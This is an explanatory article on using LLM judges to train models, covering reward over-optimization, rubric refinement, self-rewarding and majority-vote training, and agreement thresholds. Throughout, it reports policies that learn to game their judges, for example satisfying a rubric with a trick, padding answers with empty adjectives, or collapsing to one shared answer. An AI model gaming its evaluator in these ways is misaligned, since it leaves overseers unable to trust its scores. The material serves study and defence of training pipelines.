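The judge's mistakes about bad answers soon stop mattering because the policy no longer produces those answers. At a β of 0.1, less than 1 percent of the policy's answers come from the lower half of the judge's ranking, and 63 percent come from the top tenth. The judge's mistakes about good answers, however, produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

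Real judges are least accurate when comparing very good answers, which is where this theory requires the most accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the original rubrics gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in 66 percent of pairs from a weak model but only 40 percent of pairs from a stronger one. The 40 percent doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing, because ties counted as mistakes and the rubrics often gave two very good answers the same score.

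To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that told them apart. Two answers to one medical question tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. With rubrics refined on several varied pairs, accuracy on the stronger model's answers rose to 48 percent. The trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22 to 34 percent on health questions and from 37 to 50 percent on finance. Over-optimization began later but still occurred. A less varied set of pairs gave slightly higher accuracy (49 percent) but a worse policy, so accuracy among the best answers didn't fully explain how good the policy was.

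### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak, or to go back to a copy of the policy saved there. In the science run of Yang and colleagues, this would have helped more than removing criteria. The ordinary policy peaked at 67.5, while the policy trained with half the criteria removed averaged 57.4 late in training. Picking the best of 30 measurements overstates the peak somewhat, but is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. The two remedies also work together, since the highest peak, 69.8, came from a run with criteria removed.

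Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model but didn't improve quality at any given distance from it. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The training judge's score can't show when to stop. In all four runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or just before the end. They propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and a program calculates how probable the same answers would be without the rubric:

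gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it), per token

The gap is negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and its correlation with that score was at least 0.91. The method uses the rubric as its standard, so it probably can't detect a fault in the rubric.

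### Fresh labels

Collecting more labels before training extends the safe range slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the largest achievable gain depends on the number of labels, M, and the KL divergence, K. Up to constants, it grows in proportion to:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once the KL divergence from the starting model, K, exceeds ln M, where M is the number of labels, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. Going from 600 to 300,000 labels roughly doubles ln M and therefore the safe KL divergence, but it raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The formula fit well when the researchers trained small reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They tested it by selecting and reweighting answers, without training a policy.

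This limit assumes that the labels cover answers chosen without any knowledge of their quality. Labels on the policy's latest answers could do better, because they show the judge the answers it is about to misjudge. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times at equal distances:

extra quality = b × d × ln k

Taken literally, this makes the peak k times as high, which can't continue for long. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but did not test it.

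Experiments with trusted feedback suggest that updates may have to be very frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which an error-free checker replaced a faulty one at regular intervals. Using the error-free checker every tenth step was enough to get policies past a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policies kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. In another experiment, retraining a judge on text it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses, but a new search still found text that the retrained judges wrongly accepted in 9 to 31 percent of cases.

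### Updating the rubric

A better judge cannot make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The three panel models chose the trained policy on 86 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78 percent when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less factually correct, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out.

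*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric during training. GPT-4.1 writes a good answer to each prompt in advance, and at every step a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with it. If the policy's answer met a criterion through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any answer that breaks a ban gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference between the two answers into a criterion. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the policy returned a computer program because the rubric asked only for "a script". The new rule required a broadcast script.

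The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps and used Gemini 3 Pro to compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked near step 100 and then declined. Adding two general rules against tricks delayed the decline until about step 220. With *CARE*, the win rate reached 47 percent at step 300 and was still rising. Repeated runs confirmed the late improvement.

The method needs a good answer written in advance, so it suits tasks for which one is available. When people checked the judge's decisions about tricks, they agreed with 99 percent of those made with such an answer and 67 percent of those made without one. It is also unclear whether the improvement lasts, because Liu and colleagues' policies took 700 steps or more to find their most effective way of misleading judges.

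## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgments?

A model that trains on its own judgments usually improves at first, sometimes as fast as one trained on correct answers. The gains then level off, or the model learns to earn rewards for wrong answers and its accuracy collapses. Most of these experiments measure accuracy against known answers, mainly in mathematics. The work on self-rewarding models instead uses GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, people to evaluate the results.

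### The generation-verification gap

Self-judging can work because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku takes a search, for example, while checking a finished one only takes a look at each row, column and box. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a number. A model writes many answers, judges them itself and keeps those it approves of. Then:

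generation-verification gap = average quality of the answers kept − average quality of all answers

If the next version of the model learns to write answers like those it kept, the gap is the improvement from one round of training. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the gap follows from Youden's J and the share of good answers, x:

gap = J × x × (1 − x) ÷ pass rate

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are good, and the model approves 32 of these and 24 of the 60 bad ones. Its J, the share of good answers it approves minus the share of bad ones it approves, is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Of the 56 answers it keeps, 57 percent are good, so the gap between the kept answers and the full set is 17 points. As with GRPO, a J of zero would bring no improvement.

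Whether a second round helps depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes:

| Rounds of filtering | Good answers, if the mistakes are new each time | Good answers, if the mistakes repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 57% |
| 3 | 84% | 57% |

In the last column, the only bad answers left after one round are those the model judges to be good. It now approves every answer, so J and the gap are both zero.

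Results for real models look more like the last column. Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own judgments of grade-school mathematics answers for several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. The models also became less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts, possibly because they had rejected rare but correct answers.

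Some tasks have no gap. Qwen2 72B answered 41 percent of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it can't use that fact to check an answer either. On small sudokus, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent, but smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. Those models couldn't reason carefully enough to check a sudoku, even though checking one is easy in principle.

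### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both policy and judge:

1. The researchers trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept only judging examples that agreed with human rankings.
2. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer from 0 to 5. It did the scoring three times, and the researchers averaged the results.
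3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO.
4. The new model then repeated steps 2 and 3.

Two rounds of training on its own judgments raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 percent, as judged by GPT-4. In a small blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models' answers. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its pairwise accuracy against human rankings rising from 78.7 to 81.7 percent.

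These results don't show how long such gains can last. The average answer more than doubled in length, which may have made GPT-4's evaluations more favorable. The model improved less in mathematics and reasoning than in other subjects. The training also had outside help from Claude 2, which compared saved copies of the model to decide when each round should stop.

Later experiments ran for longer. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9 percent to 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5 percent over four rounds of the same method, so the fourth round added only 0.6 points. When the model also judged its own judgments and trained on the results, it reached 39.4 percent. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judging Llama 3 model fell from 21.8 to 16.9 percent in its third round, possibly in part because the experiment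 reused the same prompts every round.

### Majority vote as the reward

If a problem has a short final answer, a policy can grade its own answers by majority vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the policy answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1 and all others received 0, and the policy trained on 32 of the answers with GRPO. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The policy trained on the test questions, but without the reference answers.

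The vote picked the right answer to only 37 percent of these questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain the success by noting that 92 percent of the rewards were still correct. Suppose a policy answers "What is 17 times 24?" ten times. It gives the correct answer, 408, once, the wrong answer 398 twice, and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 398, but seven of the ten rewards are still correct, because the seven other wrong answers each receive a 0, as they should.

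That 92 percent makes the vote look more reliable than it is, for the same reason that percent agreement can mislead. In the example, the vote fails the only good answer and passes two of the nine bad ones, so its J is −0.22. Whenever the vote is wrong, its true positive rate on that question is zero. A majority vote therefore grades answers perfectly on questions the policy usually gets right, but its feedback is harmful on the questions where the policy most needs correcting.

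*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows what this does to a single question. With a KL penalty of strength β, fully optimizing against the vote multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1 ÷ β). Suppose β is 1 and the policy's most common answer is a wrong one that it gives 40 percent of the time, while it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time. After one such optimization, the wrong answer's share rises to 64 percent and the right answer's falls to 18 percent. After a second, the shares are 83 and 8 percent.

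Longer training runs eventually failed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on other problems at first rose as fast as it did when training on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. By then the policy was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns full reward under a majority vote because all the answers agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a policy that reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, apparently because "0" was most likely to match the other answers.

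He et al. found the same rise and fall with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports one exception, a small Qwen model specialized in mathematics, which stayed stable on math problems.

Training on few questions is much safer. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but they did with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when there are few questions, the policy soon settles on one answer to each. All its rewards are then equal, so learning stops before the policy learns to give every question the same answer. This probably helped Zuo and colleagues, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. Their largest experiment raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 7.9 to 24.0 percent on the same 30 questions,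 but it doesn't show whether a model of that size would avoid collapse during long training on thousands.

### Confidence as the reward

A policy can also earn rewards for being confident, which requires no vote and no final answer to compare. One version rewards the probability of the whole answer:

reward = probability of the first word × probability of the second × … × probability of the last

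Scoring an answer by the product of its word probabilities favors short answers. If every word has a probability of 90 percent, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a 50-word answer scores 0.005. In experiments by He and colleagues, the policy's answers became too short. Averaging confidence over the words avoids this problem but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Policies trained on two such averages began to repeat themselves.

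A third version, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's next-word predictions are from treating all words as equally likely. In He and colleagues' experiments, it declined more slowly, at about the same rate as majority vote. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, it collapsed after about 200 steps on the mathematics model that remained stable with majority vote.

Confidence rewards mostly strengthen what the policy already does. He et al. trained a policy on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only raised the policy's confidence in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Training on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong still taught the policy to solve two other problems.

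### Mistakes the judge can't see

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose an explanation for how a policy can learn from wrong votes. Each training step combines the updates from hundreds of questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the policy's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question. Mistakes specific to one question push the policy in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while mistakes of the same kind on every question add up.

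To test this, they measured the cosine between the update under various rewards and the update under correct answers. The cosine is 1 if the two updates have the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives their estimates for Qwen3-1.7B with a very large batch of questions. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with correct rewards |
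|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, flipped in favor of short answers | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same, with more flips | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| A learned reward model | | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | | 0.90 |

When the same share of rewards was wrong, random mistakes left the direction of training intact, but a consistent preference for short answers nearly destroyed it. Errors that a policy shares with its judge can do the same kind of damage. A shared bias, such as treating a confident tone as a sign of correctness, affects many questions at once, and self-judging cannot correct it because the judge rewards it.

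The result explains the early success of majority vote better than its later failure. Wrong votes are mostly unrelated errors at first, but once the policy learns to give the same answer to every question, it makes the same mistake on all of them. Wilson and colleagues analyzed only the first 20 steps of training, long before the collapses described above. Even in those steps, rewarding correct answers produced a better policy than rewarding the majority vote. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B's majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority vote and to 84.5 percent with correct answers. With one attempt per question, the gains were much closer, at 24 and 26 points. Training on the majority vote mainly made the policy give its preferred answer more consistently.

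Plesner and colleagues trained a Qwen3 8B policy with a judge built on the same model, and the policy ended below its starting score even though the judge had an F1 of about 0.76. Shared errors might also explain this result, though they did not establish the cause. As of November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the lack of a formal theory of when a model's own labels are reliable as an obstacle to designing better methods.

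### What outside information adds

An outside judge can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's own judgment, as long as it makes different mistakes. In the filtering example, the model approved 32 good answers and 24 bad ones, and it could not separate them any further. Suppose an outside judge has the same error rates, passing 80 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones, but its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. It would pass about 26 of those good answers and 10 of the bad ones, raising the share of good answers from 57 to 73 percent.

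When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on its own majority-vote answers, its performance peaked and then collapsed. The same model, trained on the same problems with correct answers, kept improving past that point. A few correct answers can also prevent much of the damage. Having them for 1 percent of the problems, or about 174, was enough to show when to stop training, and at that point the model was close to its best on other tests too.

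Remedies that use no outside information are less certain. Shafayat and colleagues got stable training by taking all votes from the untrained model, or by using only the third of the problems on which the votes agreed most. But Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model are nearly as accurate as fresh votes, yet reproduce much less of the update that correct answers would give. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the vote is decisive, which does not filter out a mistake the policy makes nearly every time.

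*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer wins a larger share of the model's votes each round, and how checking answers with a tool can overturn it. Compilers and proof checkers also have the advantage, according to He and colleagues, that they don't become less reliable as the policy changes. This is true of the checking program itself, but a policy can still learn to exploit gaps in a set of unit tests.

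He and colleagues also tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80. They count this as an external reward because the arithmetic is so easy to check. But the model was its own judge, so the result is better evidence of a large generation-verification gap than of the value of outside information. A version of the model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

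A developer needs some correct answers even to find out whether a model can safely judge itself. A paper by He and colleagues proposes a short trial of training with majority vote, which counts the steps until fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are right. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The paper says the trial needs no correct answers, but a developer couldn't tell which rewards were right without them.

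## How do practitioners set the bar before automating?

Practitioners usually borrow a minimum level of agreement from another field, or require the judge to do about as well as individual human raters. None of the common cut-offs comes from training experiments; researchers proposed them to measure agreement among doctors, coders or essay graders. Most published accounts also describe judges that filter or monitor a product's output, which is easier than judging for training because the model being judged doesn't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

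### Conventional cut-offs

The best-known cut-offs for Cohen's kappa come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as arbitrary, and their example was how consistently neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

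Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits go back to a 1969 study of violence on television. Krippendorff also advises researchers to choose the limit according to how harmful a wrong conclusion would be.

The closest precedent is automated essay scoring, where a program takes over work from a human grader. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, use weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

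weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

The program's weighted kappa with human graders must be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human graders. If two people reach 0.85, the program needs 0.75. If they reach only 0.65, the program still needs 0.70, so it must agree with people better than they agree with each other. The 0.70 minimum is loosely based on the fact that its square is 0.49, meaning that one set of scores explains about half of the variation in the other.

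Fixed cut-offs can reject a useful judge, since kappa also depends on how common good answers are. Judge B's kappa, for example, falls to 0.14 when 99 percent of the answers are good. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that agreement between human raters in existing benchmarks is also often below the conventional cut-offs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models with nine ways of reducing bias. The best combination agreed with the benchmark labels 71.0 percent of the time, but its kappa was 0.549, which is only "moderate".

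A judge can also pass these cut-offs and still train policies badly. All five judges that Liu and colleagues compared had an alpha above 0.80 with the reference judge, yet the policies trained with them declined, never did well or learned to mislead judges. Plesner and colleagues used a minimum accuracy of 80 percent to choose among training judges, and it worked little better.

### Published guidance

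*Build an expert judge*, a Chrome for Developers guide from Google, applies a kappa cut-off of 0.61 to the human labelers instead of the judge. Ideally, three experts label 30 to 50 examples. If their kappa is below 0.61, they clarify the rubric and try again. Their majority label then becomes the standard for the judge, and the developer sets separate targets depending on which kind of mistake is worse. For example, a toxicity judge should catch every toxic slogan, even if it also flags some harmless ones, while a judge of whether a slogan suits a brand should balance the two kinds of mistake.

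The order makes sense because a judge can't follow a rubric that experts interpret differently. But the samples are small. If two experts label 40 examples, half of them good, a measured kappa of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.86. A companion page, *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, suggests testing the judge on 10 good examples and 20 bad ones. Using more bad examples helps measure how many the judge misses, but a judge that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14 percent of bad outputs in general.

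Google published broader advice on auditing judges in October 2026. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it recommends three checks:

- Run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its score changes.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance.
- Use at least two different models, and have separate judges score separate criteria.

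Lagonsin mentions no cut-off for any of these. Repeated runs do not reveal a consistent bias, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* also points out. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right if they make the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Many teams revise a judge until it passes. The hamel.dev guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends refining the prompt until agreement with a domain expert is acceptable. Each revision is another attempt at the same test, which makes any cut-off easier to reach by luck. The final check should use new examples, as the Chrome guide advises, although the 15 to 20 it recommends are too few to reveal uncommon mistakes.

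*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends publishing the full table of counts along with any agreement coefficient, so that readers can calculate both error rates and see how common each label was.

### Netflix's comparison with human raters

Netflix compares its judge with individual raters every week instead of using a fixed cut-off. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. Three judges each check the explanation against a different required criterion. If any of them rejects it, the generator tries again with the judge's reason in its prompt. After three failed retries, the system drops the explanation.

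The team tuned the judges on about 900 human-labeled explanations, of which 54 percent were bad. Bad explanations are much rarer in the system's normal output, but a balanced set gives better estimates of both error rates. Raters also wrote down why each bad explanation failed, and the team tuned the judges to reject explanations for the same reasons, because a wrong reason would push the generator in the wrong direction even if the verdict was right.

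During the experiments, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations a week. The sample included explanations the judge had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. The majority label counted as correct. For each measure, such as the share of bad explanations caught, the judge had to satisfy:

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

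Suppose three raters catch 84, 88 and 92 percent of the bad explanations. Their average is 88 and their standard deviation is 4, so the judge must catch at least 80 percent, which is two standard deviations below the average. If the raters catch 76, 88 and 100 percent, the average is still 88 but the standard deviation is 12, so the judge needs to catch only 64 percent.

Kong and colleagues want the bar to fall in this way so that a difficult week doesn't count against the judge. However, the bar also falls if the guidelines are vague or one rater is careless, and a standard deviation from three people is very uncertain. The essay-scoring rule limits this problem by using a fixed minimum as well as a comparison with people, and Netflix could do the same.

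The judge stayed above the bar throughout a five-week test on the mobile app, so the retuning process never ran on live traffic. In the weekly reviews, people still noticed problems that the scores did not show. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing. Others satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting", according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's October 2026 blog post. A judge used as a filter would let through some dull sentences this way, but a policy trained on the same judge could learn to put the adjective in every explanation.

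### When failures are rare

If bad outputs are rare, most of a judge's flags can be wrong even when the judge is very accurate. Suppose 0.5 percent of 10,000 outputs are bad, and a judge catches all 50 but also flags 1 percent of the 9,950 good ones, or about 100. Only about a third of its 150 flags are right, although it is right on 99 percent of all outputs and its Youden's J is 0.99.

The table gives the share of flags that are right for a judge that catches every bad output.

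| Share of bad outputs | 1% of good outputs flagged | 0.1% of good outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% |

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 21 automated judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each judge looks for one kind of failure. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6 percent) were right. The team then rewrote most of the rubrics to flag only clear failures, chose the best model for each judge, and had most judges read each output up to five times, flagging it only if every reading found a failure. These changes reduced the total to 88 flags, of which 43 (49 percent) were right.

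The improvement is large but uneven. Two judges that check for cut-off or malformed text produced 30 of the 43 correct flags. The other 19 judges were right on only 13 of their 58 flags, or 22 percent. The two audits also used different methods, as the team sorted the first set of flags partly by fixed rules and read all of the second set by hand. The team tuned the judges and measured the result on the same test cases, so the judges may do worse on new ones.

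A stricter rule for flagging can also miss more real failures. To check this, the team wrote 570 deliberately severe failures, and the revised judges caught all of them. The judge with the smallest set was tested on only 12 cases, so its true catch rate could be as low as 74 percent. The check doesn't show how many milder failures the judges now miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that risk because other safeguards protect students, and the judges only decide what analysts read.

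These judges would be poor sources of reward because each flags only about 0.17 percent of outputs on average. At that rate, 97 percent of GRPO groups with 16 answers would contain no flag, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Training requires a judge that can distinguish ordinary answers from each other, which a judge built to find rare disasters with few false alarms doesn't need to do.

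When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day, even though the product had not become less accurate. In a training run, such an upgrade would change what the policy gets rewarded for, so developers should keep the judge's version fixed.

### Judges used in training

When developers describe the judges they use in training, they tend to explain how they limited the damage from mistakes rather than what level of agreement they required. One of DeepSeek's precautions for R1, for example, was to use preference-based reward models only for the last few hundred steps. Public benchmarks provide another check, but Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model also depends on the policy.

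Netflix has not yet trained its generator on its judges' scores, but Kong and colleagues suggest a way to do so. Each required criterion would become a constraint that the policy must satisfy at a set level, and training would improve only the softer qualities, such as style. With an ordinary weighted sum, a policy can make up for failing a required criterion by scoring well on style. Constraints would prevent this, but the policy could still exploit a criterion that the judge applies badly.

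### How the bar moves with the cost of errors

A developer can compare judges by the expected cost of their mistakes. If p is the share of bad answers:

cost per answer = p × false positive rate × cost of passing a bad answer + (1 − p) × (1 − true positive rate) × cost of failing a good answer

Suppose a strict judge passes 70 percent of good answers and 2 percent of bad ones, while a lenient judge passes 95 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones. The lenient judge has the higher Youden's J (the share of good answers passed minus the share of bad answers passed), at 0.75 against 0.68. But if 10 percent of answers are bad, the strict judge is better when passing a bad answer does more than 12.5 times as much harm as failing a good one. If half of the answers are bad, that threshold falls to about 1.4 times.

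Netflix made a similar choice when it tuned its judges, weighting the share of bad explanations caught three times as heavily as the share of good ones passed. It reasoned that a bad explanation damages trust, while a missing one only wastes an opportunity. Because the weights apply to rates rather than individual explanations, if 10 percent of explanations were bad, passing one bad explanation would count as much as rejecting 27 good ones.

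Developers can also move the bar without changing the judge, by running it several times and choosing how many votes it takes to flag an output. Suppose a judge flags 10 percent of good outputs and 90 percent of bad ones each time, and its mistakes are random. With three runs, the results are:

| Votes needed for a flag | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 99.9% |
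| Two | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

MagicSchool requires a unanimous vote because its analysts' time is scarce. Learning Commons, which publishes judges for educational material, recommends a majority vote, for example across three runs. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, both rules give the same result.

When a panel of different models is too lenient, requiring fewer votes to reject an output can compensate. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports on the 14 judges from *Beyond Consensus*. They caught fewer than a quarter of the bad outputs, so a majority seldom voted against one. Counting an output as bad when at least four judges rejected it reduced the largest error in the panel's estimates from 14.8 to 2.8 percent. Correcting the estimates with five human-labeled datasets, which took about 200 hours, reduced it to 1.2 percent.

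A judge's systematic mistakes do more harm in training than random ones, because the policy can learn to produce whatever feature misleads the judge. A false positive rate of 5 percent may be acceptable when the errors are scattered, but too high when they all involve invented references. The bar should also be higher for longer runs, because the policy has more time to find such a feature and produce it more often. For criteria where a mistake could injure someone, a developer may need human review however well the judge scores.

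### A procedure assembled from the evidence

The following procedure combines findings from the experiments above. No published study has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are starting points.

1. Measure how well people agree with each other. At least three people should label about 100 of the policy's answers independently, with a "maybe" option for answers that could go either way. If they often disagree, clarify the rubric before testing a judge. The same labels can serve for the alternative annotator test.
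2. Estimate the judge's true and false positive rates on the policy's own answers, separately for each important criterion. Showing that the false positive rate is below about 3 percent takes 100 bad answers without a mistake. In a separate sample, have the judge pick the best of many answers to each prompt, and have people read its choices. Training will make answers like these more common.
3. Check how the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. Measure how often it prefers the better of two answers, how often it ties them, and how many groups receive identical rewards.
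4. Run a small training pilot. Train one policy with the judge and others with random rewards or rewards for format alone. People should then compare the policies' answers without knowing which is which. About 200 comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 60-to-40 preference, while detecting a 55-to-45 preference takes about 800.
5. Fix a stopping rule before the full run. Have a second judge, preferably from another company, score a fixed set of test prompts every 20 steps or so. If its score stays below the peak for several checks, stop and return to the best saved copy. If either judge's score suddenly jumps, pause until people have read the answers.
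6. Schedule human audits by training step, because the policy can change a great deal within a day. People should read about 50 of the answers that the judge currently scores highest. If 5 percent of such answers contain a trick, a sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one. When an audit finds a new kind of mistake, measure the error rates again.

A pilot can rule out a judge but can't guarantee that a longer run will go well. In the experiments described earlier, some policies took several hundred steps to find a judge's weaknesses. A 100-step pilot could easily miss these, so the procedure continues to check the judge during the full run.

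The human work is substantial but affordable, at about 950 judgments plus the extra sample of the judge's top choices. Three labels for each of 100 answers make 300. If half of the policy's answers are bad, 200 more labels, on four answers to each of 50 prompts, cover the error rates and the ranking check. A pilot adds 200 comparisons, and five audits of 50 answers add 250. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per judgment, the 950 cost roughly $1,000, and much more if the raters are physicians. Gemma 4 26B can grade a 100-step HealthBench run for about $43, so checking a judge that cheap costs far more than running it.
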